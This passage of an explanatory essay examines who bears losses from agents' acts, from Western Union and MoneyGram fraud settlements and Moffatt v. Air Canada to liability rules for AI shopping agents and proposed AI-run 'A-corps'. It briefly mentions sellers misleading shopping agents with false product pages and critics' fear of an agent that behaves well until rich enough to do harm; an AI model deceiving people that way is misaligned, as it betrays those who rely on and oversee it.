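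The firms could protect her privacy better by letting one issuer check her passport and give each firm a different number for her. A firm that banned her would receive the same number if she applied again, so it would recognise her without knowing her name. But the ten firms couldn't match their numbers to each other's, so the others wouldn't know that one had banned her unless the issuer told them. The issuer would then know every firm she had dealt with.

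## Money-transfer agents and Air Canada: who pays for an agent's acts

Western Union and MoneyGram send cash around the world, but other businesses, such as grocers and chains of chemists, run most of the counters where people hand it over. These businesses, called money-transfer agents, work under contract and earn a commission on each transfer, and some of them helped thieves.

1. A caller tells a retired man in Pennsylvania that his grandson is in jail abroad and needs $2,000.
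2. The man pays cash at a local outlet and reads the reference number to the caller.
3. An accomplice collects the money at an outlet in another country.
4. The owner of that outlet asks no questions and keeps a share.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, says such money is nearly impossible to recover once an outlet has paid it out. The man could hardly sue a shopkeeper on another continent, so his best hope was that Western Union or MoneyGram would be held responsible for what the shop did.

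### A duty that no contract removes

American law requires money-transfer companies to run an effective programme against money laundering. In 2004 the Treasury's FinCEN said this meant vetting outlets abroad, monitoring them according to their risk, and correcting or dropping the bad ones. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, how closely a company must monitor an outlet depends partly on whether the outlet's owners have suspected links to crime, whether it follows its own anti-laundering programme, and which markets it serves.

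The outlets have duties too, so each side might try to leave the work to the other. Orrick's *FinCEN Highlights Existing AML Program Obligations on MSB Principal-Agent Relationships* (2016) quotes FinCEN as saying that the company "remains independently and wholly responsible" for its own programme. Neither side can escape liability by pointing to a contract. Operators of AI agents face no general rule like this, so they can try to pass most of the risk to users in their terms of service.

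### Fifteen fraud reports in 120 days

In 2004 Western Union's security department proposed guidelines that would effectively have suspended any outlet that paid out 15 transfers reported as fraud within 120 days. The company didn't adopt them. If it had, it would have acted against more than 2,000 outlets by 2012, according to the Justice Department's *Western Union Admits Anti-Money Laundering and Consumer Fraud Violations, Forfeits $586 Million*.

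Busy outlets were valuable to Western Union. One in the Los Angeles area sent more than $310 million to China in five years. About half of that money was sent illegally, because the senders used false identification and split their payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Western Union employees fought to keep this outlet and several others like it. The company also paid bonuses to outlets it knew were helping customers split payments.

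MoneyGram had clearer instructions from a 2009 FTC order, which required it to investigate any outlet that received two fraud complaints within 30 days, or whose complaints reached 5 per cent of the transfers it received in a month. MoneyGram did not restrict one large chain until about mid-2013, although that chain drew more fraud complaints than any other MoneyGram agent worldwide. Fraud made up as much as half of the transfer activity at some of the chain's locations. The FTC alleged that MoneyGram disciplined small family shops but treated large chains more leniently.

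| Year | Who paid | Sum | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | MoneyGram | $100 million | Aided wire fraud, no effective programme against laundering |
| 2017 | Western Union | $586 million | The same two offences, between 2004 and 2012 |
| 2017 | MoneyGram's former compliance chief | $250,000 | Failures in the programme he ran |
| 2018 | MoneyGram | $125 million | Breaches of the 2009 order and of its 2012 settlement |

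The compliance chief was Thomas Haider, who left MoneyGram in 2008. FinCEN first set his penalty at $1 million, according to Steptoe's *Former MoneyGram CCO Settles with FinCEN and US Attorney's Office*. Thomson Reuters reports that his lawyers argued the law didn't allow penalties on individuals for a company's failures, but a federal judge disagreed. Haider settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban on compliance work at any money-transfer company.

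According to Mondaq's *CCO of Money Transfer Company Settles Case Involving AML Compliance Failures*, the chief compliance officer acknowledged that he let outlets continue despite evidence of fraud and had no policy for closing the riskiest ones. He also acknowledged setting up the programme so that the analysts who reported suspicious activity to FinCEN couldn't see customers' fraud reports. A marketplace would make the same mistake if its complaints desk never passed customers' complaints about operators to the team that approves AI agents.

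Bethencourt reports in *US Treasury Department Settles with Former MoneyGram Compliance Chief* that Haider failed to overcome resistance from the sales division. A personal penalty gives the next compliance chief a reason to fight harder, but also a reason to drop every outlet she has doubts about, which is how de-risking starts.

### Did the fraud fall?

Fraud at MoneyGram didn't fall enough after the first settlement. The company received at least 295,775 fraud complaints between January 2013 and April 2018, or about 4,600 a month, and a small share of its agents accounted for most of them. Its system for blocking known fraudsters malfunctioned for 18 months in 2015 and 2016. Between April 2015 and October 2016, the company processed at least $125 million in fraudulent transfers, according to the Justice Department's *MoneyGram International Inc. Agrees to Extend Deferred Prosecution Agreement,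 Forfeits $125 Million*.

The stricter 2018 settlement required MoneyGram to block people named in certain fraud complaints within two days, require government identification for every transfer worldwide, and restrict or drop outlets with many suspect transfers. There seems to be no comparable public count of complaints since then, so outsiders can't tell whether these measures worked. Even a fall in complaints wouldn't prove that they did, because thieves may have switched to gift cards or cryptocurrency.

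The penalties reached the right party, and the government set the money aside for victims. If MoneyGram earned 5 per cent in fees, $125 million of fraud brought it about $6 million, and it forfeited 20 times that. Deutsche Bank's penalty was far smaller relative to the sums involved. But MoneyGram's penalty came years after the first order, while the managers who kept a busy outlet open in 2010 could expect its fees that month.

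Western Union and MoneyGram also agreed to refund victims in certain cases, Western Union when it hadn't followed the anti-fraud procedures and MoneyGram when its outlets hadn't. This rule could suit AI agents, because a firm would pay only if it skipped the required checks. It works only if someone other than the firm sets the procedures.

The FTC's two triggers would also suit a marketplace deciding which operators to investigate, since the complaint count catches large operators and the percentage catches small ones. But an operator with 20 orders a month reaches 5 per cent with a single complaint. If 2 per cent of its orders normally lead to a complaint, it will reach that threshold by chance in about a third of months. So many false alarms are acceptable if each leads to a phone call, but not if each leads to automatic suspension.

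### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew and applied in time. Air Canada refused to pay and later offered a C$200 coupon.

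Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. The airline argued it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

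Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed its customer reasonable care and didn't take enough care to make the chatbot accurate, and because Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

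Lawyers cite the Air Canada case far more often than its authority justifies. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, and its decisions don't bind the courts, other tribunals or its own members in later cases. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot had only given bad advice. If an AI agent had instead agreed to a C$50,000 contract for the airline, a court would first have to decide whether the contract bound the airline.

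### When an agent's act binds its principal

The law has two main ways to decide who pays for a human agent's acts. One is actual authority, which an agent has when the principal's words or conduct give her good reason to think she may do something. If the dental clinics tell their receptionist to order gloves, she has actual authority to do so.

Apparent authority depends on what the principal's conduct could reasonably lead the outsider to believe. Suppose the receptionist has ordered gloves from the wholesaler every month for two years, and the clinics have paid every invoice. On Monday her manager privately tells her to stop ordering, and on Tuesday she orders 20 cases. The clinics probably still owe the money, because they led the wholesaler to trust her and never told it that her authority had ended.

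An agent's own claims don't create apparent authority, so an AI agent's statement that "I buy for the clinics" proves nothing. A mandate signed by the clinics or a history of paid invoices can support the claim because it comes from the clinics themselves. Even then, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that authority often depends on facts an outsider can't observe, such as what a board approved or what someone told the agent.

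The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. Electronic-transactions law reaches a similar result. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every American state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises these contracts, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

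The 1999 act therefore makes it hard for a buyer to disown an order just because software placed it. Its drafters were mostly thinking of simpler programs, but in their official comments they anticipated that software might one day act autonomously and left courts room to adapt. The act also lets a person undo some mistakes she makes while dealing with another party's program, if the program gave her no chance to correct them. It has no similar rule for a person whose own agent makes the mistake.

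### One wrong $500 purchase

When a purchase through an agent goes wrong, who pays depends on what caused the problem. Suppose a shopper has a 45-centimetre gap in her kitchen. She gives her agent her card and tells it to buy a dishwasher that fits, for up to $600. A 60-centimetre machine arrives, and her card is charged $500.

**The agent misread her instructions.** The shop sold exactly what the agent ordered, so the contract probably stands. American law caps her liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, but use is "unauthorised" only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority. She gave the agent her card and told it to buy a dishwasher, so the cap probably doesn't protect her. With a debit card, a payment by someone to whom she gave the card details generally doesn't count as unauthorised unless she had already told her bank to stop honouring that person's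 payments. If a court decided that software isn't "someone", the payment would count as her own.

She can ask the shop to take the machine back, but American law gives her no general right to return an online purchase. In the European Union she usually has 14 days to cancel one without giving a reason, though she may have to pay for the return. Cancelling is the simplest remedy for an agent's mistake, and it doesn't require anyone to prove how the agent made its decision. The right to cancel has exceptions, such as a hotel room booked for a fixed date.

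**The seller manipulated the agent.** Suppose the shop's page falsely claimed that the 45-centimetre model was no longer available, a trick that has worked on many shopping agents. The payment is probably still authorised, but she has a claim against the seller for misleading her. Card networks let a buyer's bank reverse a payment (a chargeback) if the goods never arrive or don't match their description. But the dishwasher does match its description, because the lie was about another product. To win, she needs a copy of the page as the agent saw it, and only the operator is likely to have one. If she wins a chargeback and the seller has disappeared, the seller's bank normally has to cover it.

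If thieves steal a customer's card number and claim to be her agent, the payment is unauthorised. On an American credit card she owes at most $50, and card networks usually waive this. With a stolen debit card, she could lose up to $500 if she takes more than two business days to report the theft after discovering it, and more if she doesn't report unauthorised charges within 60 days of receiving her statement. A bank in the European Union must generally refund her by the end of the next business day, though she may have to bear up to €50, or the whole loss if she was grossly negligent.

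The shop usually loses the $500 in that case, because card-network rules make the seller liable for most online fraud. If the cardholder confirmed the purchase through her bank's security check, known as 3-D Secure, the loss generally moves to the bank. An agent's signature is not a 3-D Secure check, so recognising an agent may not give the shop the same protection.

| What went wrong | Was the payment authorised? | Who loses the $500 first | Who might repay it |
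|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misread the request | Probably | Shopper | Shop, if it accepts a return, or operator |
| Seller misled the agent | Probably | Shopper | Seller, or the seller's bank |
| Thief impersonated the agent | No | Shop, or the card issuer after a security check | Thief, or an operator with poor security |

The dental clinics would have less protection, because many of these rules cover only consumers. If they paid by bank transfer, an American bank could often make them bear the loss from a fraudulent order, as long as the bank had followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that they had agreed to. Stablecoin payments might have no dispute process. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of over $3 million for transactions that agents on the Virtuals platform made with each other without escrow or verification.

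### One instruction, many payments

All these rules depend first on whether somebody authorised the payment. The International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) explains why that is hard to determine when an agent pays. Payment systems depend on "predictable rules, legal certainty, and clear accountability structures", and most require a bank to be able to trace each payment to an instruction from the account holder or her legal representative. An agent may instead make 50 payments under one broad mandate, and the account holder may have chosen none of them individually.

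If the agent then invents an account number and pays a stranger, it is hard to tell under existing rules whether this is unauthorised use or the customer's own negligence. The bank bears the loss if the payment is treated as unauthorised, but the customer may bear it if she is found negligent.

Davidovic and Tourpe suggest letting AI interpret the request and choose a product, but having separate code with fixed rules decide whether the payment is allowed and then carry it out. They also want a person to approve large or risky payments, though they warn that waiting for approval can leave other payments short of cash. Like the limits in AP2, these checks would stop a $5,000 charge but would not keep an agent from buying the wrong dishwasher.

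The note also has a table of eleven risks, showing who causes each one and who pays for it. AI developers or the platforms that deploy agents help to cause about half of the risks, but the table lists them as possible payers for only one, product liability. The usual payers are customers, banks and other payment firms. This is a fair picture of where losses fall if nobody changes the rules, though Davidovic and Tourpe don't say that losses should fall this way.

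### Four places to put the loss

Suppose an operator's agents make 10,000 purchases a month at $500 each, and 20 are wrong because an agent misread the request. The loss is $10,000 a month, or an average of $1 per purchase.

If the principal bears the loss, she has little reason to prevent it, because the five minutes she would spend checking each order are worth more than $1 to most people. She can set sensible limits, and she should pay for an order if she saw accurate details and confirmed it. But she can't fix the agent and may not be able to judge it.

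The operator can fix the agent for everyone at once. A $2,000-a-month testing programme that halved the errors would save $5,000 a month, but the operator has a clear reason to buy the programme only if it has to pay for the errors. The operator also holds the best evidence, since its records show what the shopper asked for and what the agent read. A rule could require the operator to produce those records or refund the shopper, much as European law requires a payment provider to show that a disputed payment was properly authenticated. The records would also protect the operator from shoppers who change their minds and blame the agent.

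A shop that bears the loss has a strong reason to refuse agents. If it earns $25 on each $500 sale, it needs 20 good orders to make up for one bad one. It could accept this operator's record of one error in 500 orders, but it would probably refuse a new two-person operator whose record it doesn't know. The shop should still pay for losses caused by what it controls, such as a false listing or an order it accepted after a check had failed.

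A credential issuer can discover that an operator is using a false name, but it can't stop an agent whose operator gave a real name from buying the wrong dishwasher. If the issuer had to pay for every mistake, it would have more reason to refuse small newcomers.

| Who bears the loss | What it can prevent | Can it pay? | Effect on small operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Loose limits, careless confirmations | $500 usually, large sums often not | Buyers may prefer famous names |
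| Operator | Misreadings, weak defences against manipulation | Large firms can, small ones need insurance | Insurance may cost them more |
| Accepting firm | False listings, skipped checks | Usually | Many shops would refuse them |
| Credential issuer | False or outdated identities | Only with capital or insurance | Issuers may refuse them |

The operator is the best party to pay first when its agent misreads a consumer's order or is manipulated. It could add about $1 to each purchase, and it could recover what it paid out from a seller that lied. The case is weaker for large business orders, because the clinics can negotiate a contract and could reasonably accept more risk for a lower price. Without a cap on liability or shared insurance, this rule would shut small operators out of the market too. Where one operator's agent hires another's, the first operator could pay the customer and then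 claim from the second, in line with the recursive approach to checking.

None of this helps if the payer has no money. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) proposes that when a bank commits to an agent's payment, it should check that insurance or other funds could cover the possible loss. Checking only the total cover isn't enough, because an operator with $500 of insurance against hackers and $500 against its own errors has $1,000 in total but can't cover two $500 errors. In the paper's test of 576 invented combinations, a check of the total alone wrongly accepted 69. The paper also separates responsibility from liability, since a record can show who did what, but who owes the money depends on law and contracts.

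### A company for agents to run

Arbel and colleagues propose giving agents money of their own that they could lose. The money would sit in a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. The dental clinics, for example, could set one up to buy supplies.

1. The clinics register the company, disclose who owns it, and put in $20,000.
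2. An agent that manages the company receives its private key. It can give other agents narrower permissions, such as buying gloves up to a stated sum.
3. A public register lists the company's keys and what each one may be used for.
4. The wholesaler checks an order's signature against the register. An order beyond the agent's permission fails the check.
5. If the company doesn't pay, the wholesaler sues it and collects from its assets.

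Any act signed with a valid key would count as the company's own, so the clinics couldn't argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority. The wholesaler wouldn't have to work out how many agents had taken part, or whether the same agent had placed both Monday's and Tuesday's orders.

Arbel and colleagues call this link to a human owner "thin" identity and think it isn't enough, because owners can't foresee or prevent everything an agent does. With money-transfer outlets, prosecutors could charge the wrongdoers as well as the companies, and they convicted 29 owners or employees of Western Union's outlets and 28 owners of MoneyGram's. Nobody can jail an AI agent, but a court could take the money and computing power it needs to pursue its goals. To do that, the court would have to identify the group of agents that share those goals, which Arbel and colleagues call "thick" identity.

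They expect A-corps to solve this without anyone looking inside the agents. An agent that holds the main key would share it only with agents it trusted to pursue the same goals, since any other agent might waste the company's assets or get it sued. Companies that shared keys carelessly would run out of money and close. Each surviving company would behave like a single, fairly consistent actor that responds to fines.

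Arbel and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that they treat software as human. They reply that agents don't need feelings, only behaviour that tends to achieve goals. Second, some critics fear an agent that behaves well until it is rich enough to do harm. They reply that it would at least gather its wealth where courts could see and seize it. The third objection is that A-corps would come to own much of the economy. They reply that governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds.

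Those answers leave several practical problems. A careless company closes only after it has failed to pay someone. If 400 cases of gloves cost $30,000 and the clinics' company has $20,000, the wholesaler loses at least $10,000. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they put in. They point out that courts can make owners pay if the owners gave the company too little money or used it for fraud. They would also accept stricter rules if experience showed a need. But a lawsuit against the clinics' owners could easily cost more than $10,000. A minimum deposit or compulsory insurance would protect the wholesaler better.

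The incentive also works only if the agent plans ahead. An agent that buys a dishwasher in two minutes and then shuts down has no future of its own to consider, unless its developers have trained it to care about the company's future. The argument that companies will organise themselves is theoretical and needs testing with real agents.

Disclosing ownership has the same weakness here as in company registers, because a nominee could register a hundred A-corps. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each one to discourage this, but cost hasn't stopped people from hiding behind shell companies. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mostly for crime.

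Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because some people harmed by an AI, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, never chose to deal with it, and because some buyers and sellers would both rather stay anonymous. They would eventually require agents that act in public to use an A-corp and require businesses to check, and they suggest that businesses that failed to check might share liability for the harm. That would push shops towards refusing every agent without a credential, including one that a hobbyist runs on her own computer. They also describe a lighter version, limited to high-risk fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. Under it, the hobbyist could still use her agent to buy a dishwasher without setting up a company, and she would still bear the loss if it ordered the wrong size.
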